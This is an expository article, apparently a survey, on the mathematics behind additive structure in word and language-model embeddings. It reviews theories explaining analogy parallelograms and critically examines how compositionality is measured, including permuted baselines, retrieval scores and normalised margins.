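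Every occurrence of "tax rate" is also an occurrence of "tax", with nearly the same neighbours. The contexts of "tax" are therefore a mixture of those it shares with "rate" and those it doesn't. Averaging the two vectors reinforces the shared part, while the unshared parts, being roughly unrelated, partly cancel out. Let a be the fraction of occurrences of "tax" that are not next to "rate", and b the fraction of occurrences of "rate" that are not next to "tax". With vectors scaled to length 1, Tian and colleagues proved that, for an infinitely large text, the distance between the average and the phrase's own vector is at most

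√((a² + b² + ab) / 2).

The bound is 0.12 if each word occurs without the other 10% of the time, 0.61 if it does so 50% of the time, and 1.22 if the words are almost never adjacent. The last value is the distance one would get if the vectors for the phrase and both words were all perpendicular. So the bound is small for fixed expressions but guarantees practically nothing for new combinations of words, although Tian and colleagues argue that it supports averaging for rare and unseen phrases too.

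Dependence between words can help here, even though Allen and Hospedales need independence, because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together. Each word then has the same neighbours as the phrase, and so the same vector. Their average is exactly right, and their sum is twice as long as it should be. For two fully independent words, the sum is exactly right and the average is half as long as it should be. Cosine similarity would therefore give a perfect score in both cases. The difficult pairs are those in between, like "tax" and "rate", which share only some of their contexts.

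The bound depends on assumptions about the statistics of text. The most familiar is Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word is about a hundredth as frequent as the most common one. Tian and colleagues also assume a similar law for words that occur together, and treat the probabilities of different context words as independent. The proof only works if the vectors contain a function of the probabilities that grows slowly for large values, such as the logarithm, so it doesn't work for raw probabilities.

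### How are word vectors spread out?

The other theories differ mainly in what they assume about the arrangement of words. *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney, 2017) shows that if all words were equally frequent, instead of following Zipf's law, the vector of a word that paraphrases several others would be the sum of their vectors. This assumption changes word frequencies drastically. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the most common word makes up about 9% of the text under Zipf's law, but only 0.001% if all words are equally frequent. Allen and Hospedales add that the proof assumes Skip-gram learns true conditional probabilities, which it doesn't when trained using the shortcut with random words.

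Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, start with a model of how text comes about. They imagine a topic vector t that drifts slowly and at random, and at each moment a word w appears with probability proportional to exp(t · v(w)). They assume that the word vectors point evenly in all directions. The sum that turns these numbers into probabilities is then nearly the same for every topic, and averaging over topics gives

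log p(w) ≈ ‖v(w)‖² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² / 2d − 2 log Z,

where d is the number of dimensions and Z is a constant. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(w′) from log p(w, w′) leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w) · v(w′) / d.

This is close to Levy and Goldberg's equation, but it also applies to vectors with only a few hundred entries. Arora and colleagues also noticed a problem with earlier explanations. The error in approximating PMI seems to be larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy question, so it could easily ruin the arithmetic. They argue that the arithmetic works because the low dimension reduces the effect of these errors when the vectors are evenly spread.

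Their own word vectors were fairly evenly spread, but Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that Skip-gram's word vectors occupy a narrow cone, with the context vectors on the opposite side of the space. Allen and Hospedales object to using the same vector for a word and for its role as context, because the PMI table would then have no negative eigenvalues, and the tables of typical texts do have them. (An eigenvector of such a table is a pattern across words, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the pattern contributes to the table.) An even spread would also make all the important eigenvalues about equal, but Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, found a wide range in Wikipedia.

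Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid assuming an even spread. They look at distances between words instead, and show that under a perfect fit the squared distance between the vectors for x and y decreases in a straight line with

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length. An exact analogy therefore requires king and queen to have the same csPMI as man and woman, and king and man the same csPMI as queen and woman. In Wikipedia, relations whose word pairs varied more in csPMI did have lower accuracy on the analogy test, with a correlation of −0.70. Across random word pairs, however, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance was only 0.5 in magnitude, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

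Their results also suggest why currencies do so badly. Countries and their currencies co-occurred a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 for well-known countries and their capitals. The fit to PMI is worse for rare pairs, because training penalises errors on them less.

But the proof requires each context vector to be the same positive multiple of the corresponding word vector. That is hard to reconcile with Mimno and Thompson's finding that the two sets of vectors point in opposite directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe their conditions as idealised.

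The formulas of Arora and colleagues and of Ethayarajh and colleagues both predict parallelograms, but they also contradict each other about length, so they can't both be right about the same embeddings. Common words have longer vectors in Arora's formula, while rare words do in Ethayarajh's. Ethayarajh's formula therefore puts "the" + "apple" closer to "apple" than to "the", which is convenient if rare words carry more of the meaning. The formulas differ because they imply different probabilities of a word occurring near itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that this probability is proportional to the word's frequency, and in Wikipedia the two have a correlation of 0.825. Arora's formula, applied to a word and itself, makes the probability proportional to the fourth power of the frequency.

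### Why text might have equal ratios

Proving that equal ratios give parallelograms doesn't explain why "king" and "man" should have the same ratios as "queen" and "woman". Korchinski and colleagues propose that a word is a list of attributes, such as male or female and royal or non-royal, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear near the word in text.

Take two attributes. Suppose two words with the same gender occur together 1.5 times as often as they otherwise would, and two words of different gender 0.5 times as often. For royalty, let the factors be 1.8 and 0.2. Independence means that we multiply the factors, which gives this table of how often each pair occurs together relative to chance:

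| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

In the "king" column, king − man is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4, but queen − woman is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The raw numbers don't form a parallelogram. Their ratios, however, are both 9, and the same thing happens in every column. So the parallelogram appears once we take logarithms, which turn the product of factors into a sum:

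PMI(i, j) = constant + Σₖ γₖ αₖ(i) αₖ(j).

Here αₖ(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether word i has attribute k, and γₖ measures how strongly the attribute affects the text. Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of two vectors with one entry per attribute, √γₖ αₖ. Up to a shift and a change of scale, these vectors are the two-axis picture of king and queen, obtained this time from word counts. (The formula is for attributes that half the words have. The full model also covers rarer attributes, and analogies remain exact.)

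In the model, the number of dimensions matters because a table of raw ratios contains patterns for products of attributes as well as for single attributes. One product pattern, for example, groups king with woman and queen with man. When the attributes have weak and similar effects, the product patterns are weaker than the single ones, so a short vector leaves them out and the arithmetic works. Longer vectors include them, and the arithmetic gets worse. Taking the logarithm of the ratios removes the product patterns completely. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues likewise found that embeddings based on logarithms solved more analogies than those based on raw ratios, and that their accuracy levelled off as the vectors got longer.

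Training may find these patterns one after another. *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (Dhruva Karkada and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a simplified relative of Skip-gram, starting from very small vectors, learns the eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table in order of strength. If training does follow this order, attributes that strongly affect the surrounding text should become usable for arithmetic earlier than those that affect it weakly.

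Can such a tidy model survive contact with real text? Korchinski and colleagues damaged it in three ways:

- They added random noise to every entry of the table. The strength of an attribute's pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, but the noise grows only with the square root, so a large vocabulary drowns it out.
- They deleted most of the words, since few languages have a word for every combination of attributes. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words, and keeping 15% of them removes over 97% of the table. The analogies still worked, even with some noise.
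- They deleted every direct co-occurrence of pairs such as king and queen or man and woman. This changes only one entry in each row, and accuracy hardly fell, either in the model or on Wikipedia.

The last result fits poorly with Ethayarajh and colleagues' condition, which depends on how often the two words of a pair occur together. Apparently the two words can never occur together and the analogy still isn't damaged much. How each word relates to the thousands of others matters more.

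The independence of attributes remains an assumption. Words like "bank" have several unrelated meanings, and some attributes only make sense when others are present, such as breed for dogs. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out ambiguity and hierarchy. The model shows that attributes close to independent would be enough to produce the arithmetic, but it doesn't establish which real concepts are close to independent.

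### From word pairs to language models

A language model predicts the next token from a whole text, so a table of word pairs no longer describes its task. Its last step has the same form as Skip-gram, though. If h(x) is the model's final vector for a text x, and u(y) is its output vector for a possible next token y, then

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · u(y)) / Σⱼ exp(h(x) · u(j)).

*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to connect additive structure with independence. It splits the vectors of king, queen, man and woman into four parts: the average of all four, a part for gender, a part for royalty, and an interaction that depends on both together. Up to sign, the interaction is ¼(king − queen − man + woman), which is zero exactly when the four vectors form a parallelogram.

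For the output vectors, the dot product of h(x) with king − queen − man + woman is

log [p(king | x) p(woman | x) / (p(queen | x) p(man | x))].

This is zero if gender and royalty are independent among the four words as continuations of x. For example, the model might give "king" 8%, "queen" 2%, "man" 40% and "woman" 10%. The male word is four times as likely as the female one in both the royal and the non-royal pair. If independence holds for enough texts that their vectors span the space, the interaction must be zero, and independence then holds for every text. But after a sentence about a beehive, "queen" will be far more likely than the other three words, so the interaction can't be exactly zero.

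A similar result holds for the vectors of input texts. Suppose a text's tense and subject each multiply the relative odds of any two next tokens by a factor that doesn't depend on the other. Then each text's vector is the sum of an average vector, a tense vector and a subject vector. The converse also holds, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient, whereas most earlier theories gave only sufficient conditions.

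Trager and colleagues assume that the model has learned the true distribution of the data, and they don't describe how training achieves this. They cite other work that explains it, in which the softmax (the formula for p(y | x)) and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the numbers in a network) both favour linear representations. They note that this work considers only pairs of independent two-valued concepts. Their own theorem applies only at the model's output, where the softmax is used, so it doesn't cover the arithmetic that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-2, which used vectors from inside the network.

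### Which angles mean anything?

The invertible scrambling that Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings also works on output vectors. If the text vectors change to compensate, every dot product in the formula for p(y | x) stays the same, and so do the model's predictions and training loss. So if a language model's directions for gender and royalty are perpendicular by the ordinary cosine, or aren't, that result may reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

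Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes meaning into account. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other, such as whether a noun is male or female and whether it is in English or French. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. The one they use is

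⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Using it is equivalent to rescaling the space until the output vectors vary equally in all directions, and then taking the ordinary dot product.

In the two-axis example, if the vocabulary consists of just king, queen, man and woman, the variance is 1 for gender and 0.25 for royalty, and the cosine of king and queen under the new measure is 0.6. Stretching the gender axis tenfold changed the ordinary cosine drastically. It also raises the gender variance to 100, which exactly compensates for the stretch, so the cosine under the new measure is still 0.6.

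The causal inner product also helps change a model's behaviour. Let g be the output direction from male to female words. Adding g to the text vector h(x) raises the odds of female words, but it may also affect the choice between English and French, because the ordinary dot product of g with the language direction b need not be zero. Adding Σ⁻¹g instead changes the log odds along b by bᵀΣ⁻¹g, which is zero if the two concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product.

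Park and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-2 with word pairs for 27 concepts, and the directions of most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under their inner product. Their choice of Σ assumes that separable concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, with rare and common tokens counted equally. Even under that assumption, other inner products also meet the requirement. Their choice removes one source of arbitrary angles, but a different vocabulary could still change the result.

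### Concepts that don't fit on a line

Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, if the language of a text can be English, French or German, and these three values are equally different from one another, they form a triangle, which takes two dimensions. In Trager and colleagues' decomposition, a concept with n values can occupy up to n − 1 dimensions. Addition still works because each value has a single vector that can be added to the vectors for other concepts.

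Circles are more of a problem. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for features with several dimensions that don't split into independent one-dimensional parts. In models including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the weekday circles mentioned earlier and similar circles for the months of the year. When they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday, they could change the answers by changing the models' internal vectors within the circle. This is evidence that the models use the circles to compute the answers.

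If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, "one day later" is a rotation, which no single difference vector can represent. Tuesday − Monday + Thursday should give Friday, but the nearest day to the result is Thursday. If we apply the old rule and exclude the three question words, the answer becomes Wednesday, which is one day before Thursday instead of one day after.

A circle can still arise from word counts in much the same way as a parallelogram. Suppose that how often two days of the week occur together depends only on the gap between them, and falls as the gap grows. Apart from a constant, the strongest patterns in the table of co-occurrences are then a sine wave and a cosine wave around the week, and using them as coordinates places the days on a circle. Other repeating sequences give a ring for the same reason, whereas independent two-valued attributes place words at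 the corners of a box. Subtraction doesn't isolate the step from one day to the next, but the vector for Tuesday may still add up with vectors for other concepts, such as the language of the text.

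## How is additive structure measured, and how much do models have?

Embeddings are seldom exactly additive, so researchers measure how close they come. The main method fits a vector for each concept using the embeddings of many combinations of concepts, then checks whether adding the vectors for a held-out combination's concepts predicts its embedding. Such predictions beat chance for sentences, users of a film-rating site and words with several suffixes. It is harder to say by how much, because the most common score can be nearly perfect even for an untrained network.

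### Reading attributes from embeddings

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, start with two tables that describe the same items. The attribute table A has a row for each item and a column for each attribute, with a 1 if the item has the attribute and a 0 if it doesn't. The embedding table U has the item's embedding in the same row. When the items are words and the attributes are suffixes, part of A looks like this:

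| | -er | -y | -est | -ly | -ness | -less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weightier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| weightiest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| weightily | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| weightlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Their first step is canonical correlation analysis. It looks for a weighted sum of the columns of A and a weighted sum of the columns of U that agree as closely as possible across the items:

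ρ = max corr(Aw, Uz),

where w and z are the two lists of weights and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The analysis then looks for further pairs of weights that pick up whatever the earlier ones missed.

Suppose the items are people, and the seventh entry of each person's embedding is 1 for women and 0 for men. Putting all the weight on the gender column of A and the seventh entry of U gives a correlation of 1, whatever the other entries are. So a high canonical correlation shows that a linear formula can recover some attribute from the embedding, but that attribute may account for only a tiny part of the vector.

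Because the analysis chooses the best weights, it finds some correlation even in random numbers. Guo and colleagues therefore shuffle the rows of A, so that each embedding is paired with another item's description, and run the analysis again. They repeat this 50 or 100 times. The score after shuffling is called the permuted baseline.

The true correlations exceeded the shuffled ones for sentences, users and words. The result for users is the least obvious. Their embeddings come from a million film ratings on the site MovieLens, and the training data didn't include anyone's gender, age or occupation. Even so, the strongest correlations with those attributes were about three times the permuted baseline, and they grew by about half between the 5th and the 300th pass through the ratings. What people watch evidently gives away something about who they are. (A later section covers attempts to remove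 such information.)

### Predicting the combination left out

Guo and colleagues' next step concerns the whole vector. If every embedding is the sum of vectors for the item's attributes, then

AX = U,

where X is a table with one row for each attribute, containing that attribute's concept vector. In leave-one-out reconstruction, the researchers delete one item from A and U, and find the X that fits the remaining items with the smallest squared error. They then add up the vectors for the missing item's attributes and compare the sum with its true embedding. They do this for every item in turn.

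With two attributes that have two values each, this turns out to be the king and queen formula. Let a₁ and a₂ be the vectors for male and female, and b₁ and b₂ the vectors for non-royal and royal. If we leave out queen, three equations remain:

- a₁ + b₁ = u₁₁ (man)
- a₁ + b₂ = u₁₂ (king)
- a₂ + b₁ = u₂₁ (woman)

Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives

a₂ + b₂ = u₁₂ + u₂₁ − u₁₁,

which is king + woman − man. The equations don't determine the four concept vectors individually. We could add any vector to both a₁ and a₂ and subtract it from both b₁ and b₂, and all three equations would still hold. But this doesn't change the prediction.

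For example, let u₁₁ = (1, 0), u₁₂ = (1, 2) and u₂₁ = (3, 1). The prediction is (1, 2) + (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (3, 3). If the true vector is (3.2, 2.7), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 and the cosine similarity is 0.996. Guo and colleagues also report retrieval accuracy, which is how often the true embedding is the nearest to the prediction (Hits@1) or among the nearest five (Hits@5). The candidates include the embeddings used to make the prediction. The old analogy tests excluded these, which inflated their scores.

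When attributes have more values, the method averages over several analogies. For example, the film site's users fall into 14 groups, two genders by seven age groups. The method predicts the embedding of women aged 50 by taking the embedding of men aged 50 and adding the average difference between women and men in the other six age groups.

### What counts as a good score?

To judge whether a cosine of 0.996 is good, we need to know what a bad prediction would score. Suppose we swap the labels of (1, 0) and (1, 2) in the example, so that the descriptions no longer match the embeddings. The prediction becomes (1, 0) + (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1), with a squared error of 13.73 and a cosine of 0.52.

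Now suppose that we add 10 to every entry of all four embeddings. The differences between them are exactly the same as before, but the cosines are not:

| | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, before and after the shift | 0.13 | 13.73 |
| Cosine before the shift | 0.996 | 0.52 |
| Cosine after the shift | 0.9998 | 0.987 |

After the shift, the wrong prediction also gets a cosine of almost 1, because all the vectors now point in roughly the same direction. This is a practical problem because the embeddings of many language models lie in a narrow cone. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (Liu and Neubig, 2022) gives this as the reason for the very high cosines in its tests.

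Subtracting the permuted baseline helps, but not enough. The margin between the correct and the swapped labels shrinks from 0.48 to 0.01 in the example, although the structure hasn't changed. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues use a better measure, which divides the margin by the room left above the baseline:

(true cosine − permuted cosine) / (1 − permuted cosine).

This normalised margin is 0.99 both before and after the shift.

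The permuted baseline has another weakness, which rescaling can't fix. Shuffling destroys every connection between descriptions and embeddings, so beating the baseline shows only that some connection exists, not that it is additive. In the unshifted example, we could guess, without any arithmetic, that the missing vector equals one of the two that share an attribute with it. These guesses have cosines of 0.92 and 0.93, well above the 0.52 for swapped labels. Linzen used shortcuts of this kind to test analogies, but Guo and colleagues don't report how well one would do on their data. Their p-values below 0.01 mean that the true pairing beat all 100 shuffled ones, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

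### Sentences

The sentences are 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, each labeled with three or four concepts from a list of 47. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" is labeled with location, theater name and genre. The labels occur in 90 combinations. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the sentences with the same combination, then tested whether they could predict the average for one combination from the other 89.

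They compared SBERT (a version of the language model BERT trained to produce sentence embeddings), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama-2-7b. The normalised margins for this table follow from the reported cosines:

| Model | Cosine | Permuted cosine | Normalised margin | Hits@5 | Permuted Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 57% | 4% |
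| Llama-2-7b | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 52% | 5% |

Which model is the most additive depends on the measure. Llama-2 has the highest cosine but the smallest unnormalised margin over the baseline (0.12, compared with 0.29 for SBERT), so Guo and colleagues describe its improvement as less substantial. It ranks first again after normalising, but last on retrieval. The retrieval scores are easy to interpret. For all three models, the right combination is among the nearest five more than half the time, compared with about one time in 20 for shuffled descriptions.

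Because of the averaging, these numbers are limited evidence about any single sentence. The labels record that a sentence mentions a location, but not whether it is Newark or Boston, and averaging removes most of that detail from the embeddings too. The test predicts the typical embedding of requests that mention a location, a theatre and a genre. Some labels also overlap in meaning. As Guo and colleagues point out, a theatre's name can reveal its location, so the two labels aren't really separate.

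An earlier study used much simpler sentences and tested them one at a time. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, combined ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects into 1,000 sentences of the type "The cat sat on the mat", and fitted a vector for each of the 30 words. The sum of three word vectors picked out the embedding of the left-out sentence, from all 1,000, 99.5% of the time. With shuffled sentences, it never did so more than 0.4% of the time. Here the description of each sentence is complete, since nothing varies except the three words, and every word also appears in 99 other sentences. This is about as easy as the task can get. (The paper gives two incompatible cosines for these predictions. It is 98% in the results section, but only 64% in the discussion.)

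### Film fans and suffixes

For the 14 groups of film-site users, Guo and colleagues reported a cosine of 0.97 and a Hits@1 of 94% in 2025. The 2023 study trained embeddings on the same ratings and got a cosine of 0.998, with correct retrieval for 11 of the 14 groups (79%). Shuffled groups in that study had cosines between 0.965 and 0.990, a range that includes the 2025 study's main result of 0.97. Retrieval again separates real data from shuffled data more clearly than cosine does, because it was correct for at most two of the 14 groups in any of the 2023 shuffles.

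These are averages too, over more than 400 users per group. So the finding that a 50-year-old woman's embedding is the sum of a vector for "50" and a vector for "female" applies to the average woman of 50. An individual's embedding also has to represent her own taste in films, which no demographic vector can supply. When Guo and colleagues added occupation to the 2023 test, the number of groups rose to 241, with about 25 users each, and retrieval fell to 23% (at most 8% after shuffling). This might be because occupation doesn't combine additively with age and gender, but averages over 25 people are also noisier, and there are more groups to choose from.

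Additive structure is weakest in the test on words. The test used word2vec vectors, trained on Google News, for 278 words with several suffixes, such as "weightily", and predicted each vector as the sum of a root vector and suffix vectors. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.44, higher than for any shuffle of the words. But the squared error, 39.85 in the 2025 paper, was only 9% below the lowest error from any shuffle. In the 2023 version of the experiment, the correct word was among the ten nearest to the prediction 33% of the time, compared with at most 8% for shuffled words.

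Part of the shortfall probably comes from the choice of words. The published list includes "quizzically" but no other word formed from "quiz". When "quizzically" is left out, the remaining words can't be used to learn a vector for its root, so the prediction is based only on the suffixes.

### Does training make embeddings more additive?

Guo and colleagues conclude that additive compositionality increases steadily as BERT trains. They repeated the experiment on the 90 label combinations at several points in its training, using the vector of a special token at the start of the text as the sentence's embedding. These are the results, with the plain margins worked out from their cosines:

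| Training steps | Cosine | Permuted cosine | Margin | Normalised margin | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.105 | 0.46 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.088 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.040 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.044 | 0.49 | 48% |

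The untrained network has the highest cosine, 0.988, but it scores the same with shuffled descriptions, so this number only reflects how similar the embeddings are to one another. After 20,000 steps the cosine mostly rises, as Guo and colleagues point out, but the shuffled baseline rises faster. The margin between them is largest at 20,000 steps and less than half that size at the end of training. The normalised margin peaks at 100,000 steps and otherwise hardly changes after the first 20,000. The evidence supports a jump early in training rather than a steady increase.

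The other trend they cite is a fall in squared error, from 65 at 20,000 steps to 21 at the end. But squared error depends on the length of the vectors, which can change during training, and the untrained network's error was only 29.

Even the early jump looks modest when measured by retrieval. The untrained network already gets 44%, the same as after a million steps, while shuffled descriptions get 4%. A network with random weights probably does this well because it still passes information about the words through to its output. Requests with the same labels tend to use the same words, so they get slightly similar vectors, and retrieval picks up differences too small to affect a cosine of 0.988. If so, much of what the test detects is shared vocabulary, which doesn't require any training.

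The layers of SBERT present a similar puzzle. Layer 0 in this table is the input, before the network has mixed information between words:

| Layer | Cosine | Permuted cosine | Margin | Normalised margin | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 0.49 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 0.65 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.66 | 62% |
| 6 (last) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.56 | 59% |

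Guo and colleagues report that the cosine drops abruptly in the last layer, from 0.94 to 0.78, and attribute this to specialisation for the model's task. But the permuted baseline drops much further, so the margin over it more than doubles. The embeddings are simply more spread out in the last layer than in earlier ones. There may still be a real decline, since the normalised margin falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Retrieval falls by three percentage points, or about three of the 90 combinations.

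Layer 0 also helps explain why the scores aren't higher. Guo and colleagues made SBERT's sentence embeddings by averaging the vectors of a sentence's tokens. At layer 0 each token has an essentially fixed vector, so the sentence embedding is a sum of word vectors by construction. Yet the normalised margin is only 0.49, and retrieval is 59%, no better than at the last layer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reconstruction may mean either that the combination isn't additive or that the list of attributes is incomplete. Only the second explanation is possible at layer 0, so the sums must fall short because the 47 labels don't determine which words a sentence contains.

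### Rules other than addition

A set of embeddings could follow a perfectly regular rule that isn't addition. Jacob Andreas's tree reconstruction error, from *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019), allows for this by letting the researcher choose the rule. Each item needs a description in the form of a tree, such as ((dark, blue), car). The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a rule ∗ for combining two vectors into one, and a measure of distance δ.
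2. Give each basic concept a vector, and apply the rule along the tree, which yields (dark ∗ blue) ∗ car.
3. Adjust the concept vectors to make the average distance between these results and the true embeddings as small as possible.

The remaining distance is the error. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) gives addition and a learned linear transformation as examples of rules. If the rule is addition, the brackets make no difference, and with squared distance the problem is again AX = U.

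Unlike leave-one-out reconstruction, this fit includes the items on which it is scored. In the example with four vectors, fitting all four together gives a squared error of 0.008 per item, a sixteenth of the 0.13 for predicting a vector left out. Andreas warns that some choices of rule, especially learned ones, lead to trivial solutions. A sufficiently flexible rule could store a separate answer for every combination and have zero error, no matter how chaotic the embeddings were.

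Even with a fixed rule, the raw error is hard to compare between models, because some kinds of embedding are easier to break down than others, regardless of the attributes. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), a study of how networks recognise kinds of image that they never saw in training, therefore divides the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. The later permuted baseline is similar but slightly stricter, because shuffling keeps the descriptions intact, including how often each attribute occurs and which ones occur together.

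Eric Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a broader definition in 2024. As Guo and colleagues summarise it, a representation is compositional if one can rewrite it as strings of discrete symbols and recover the meaning of the strings by a rule of low complexity. Addition is one such rule. The weekday circles from the previous section fail a test of addition, but their rule, a seventh of a turn per day, is very simple. A system that needed a separate exception for each phrase would fail both tests. The broader test is harder to apply, because no general method can compute the length of a rule's shortest possible description. Researchers have to approximate it, whereas solving AX = U takes a single line of code.

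### When the parts have embeddings of their own

In all the tests so far, the researchers solve for the concept vectors that make the sums work best. Another option is to use the embedding a language model produces for "green eggs" alone, without adjusting it, and test whether it helps predict the embedding of a longer phrase.

Liu and Neubig did this for 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed English text. They split each phrase in two according to its grammar, so that "green eggs and ham" became "green eggs" and "and ham", and obtained embeddings of the whole and both parts from BERT, GPT-2 and two relatives of BERT called RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Then they compared several ways of predicting the whole:

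- adding the embeddings of the parts
- using only the left part, or only the right
- a weighted sum, αa + βb, with the same two weights for every phrase
- a weighted sum plus a constant vector, αa + βb + c
- a small neural network

The weighted sum with a constant did best in most cases. The constant helps because it can absorb the component that all the embeddings share, which plain addition counts twice. The right part usually got more weight than the left (in BERT, 20 against 12). To correct for the narrow cone, Liu and Neubig also divided each prediction's error by the prediction's distance from the embedding of a random phrase. The weighted sum with a constant still did best in most cases.

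Names of people, places and amounts mostly fitted the formula worse than other phrases did, which makes sense, because knowing about people called Alexander and people called Hamilton doesn't tell you much about Alexander Hamilton. But when the researchers used the special token's vector as the embedding, phrases as simple as a determiner plus a noun ("the house") also fitted poorly. When they averaged over tokens instead, long phrases fitted better than short ones. At least part of this effect comes from the averaging itself, because a phrase's average is close to a weighted average of its two halves' averages unless the halves change each other's vectors a great deal.

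Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, compared six ways of combining word embeddings on 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "waterfall". They used embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, together with BERT. Besides plain and weighted addition, they tried multiplying the vectors entry by entry, stretching one vector in the direction of the other, a small neural network and ridge regression, which learns a separate matrix for each word and adds the results:

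w ≈ Pu + Qv,

where u and v are the embeddings of the two words and w is the embedding of the compound.

The baseline was the distribution of cosines between random pairs of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". The Jensen–Shannon divergence measured how far the distribution of cosines between predicted and true embeddings was from this baseline. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

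| Model | Addition: cosine | Addition: divergence | Ridge regression: cosine | Ridge regression: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest cosine for addition but by far the lowest divergence, so ranking by raw cosine would put the worst model first. OpenAI's model has a much lower cosine than the others, but its divergence is nearly as high as Google's, so its random pairs must also be less similar.

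Ridge regression had the best scores for every model, with plain addition not far behind. Multiplying entry by entry failed completely. The scores are weak evidence about how much better ridge regression is than addition. A common version of the divergence has a maximum of 0.833, and if Nagar and colleagues used it, the newer models score too close to that maximum for the divergence to distinguish the methods. For the cosines, the paper describes a held-out test set only for the neural network. Ridge regression has far more adjustable numbers than addition, so some of its advantage may come from being tested on the same data it was fitted to.

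A baseline of unrelated compounds is also easy to beat, because "book" alone is presumably closer to "bookstore" than "seashell" is. In a further experiment, Nagar and colleagues paired 12 colours with 25 nouns and compared the embedding of each phrase, such as "red ball", with various alternatives, including each word alone. In the Google and Mistral models, red + ball was closer to "red ball" than either word was, so the sum contains something that neither word supplies by itself. The sum was also closer than "ball is red-colored", and only "red-colored ball" was closer still.

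Finally, they invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". Addition predicted these as well as it did real compounds, with cosines of 0.862 and 0.854 in the Mistral model. Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from a model's architecture and not from its training data, but this doesn't follow. A model that has never seen a particular compound may still have learned from other text how to combine words. BERT is also a transformer, yet it did badly. The model also receives an unfamiliar string like "zoodough" in pieces, some of which probably also occur in "zoo" and "dough", so similar spelling may account for some of the similarity.

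### Should "hot dog" add up?

For idioms, a large reconstruction error can be a sign that the model has understood the phrase, and a model with perfectly additive embeddings would get every idiom wrong. For example, vectors for "hot" and "dog" fitted on phrases like "hot soup" and "old dog" would add up to something like "a dog that is too hot". If a model has learned that a hot dog is a sausage in a bun, its embedding of "hot dog" shouldn't be close to that sum.

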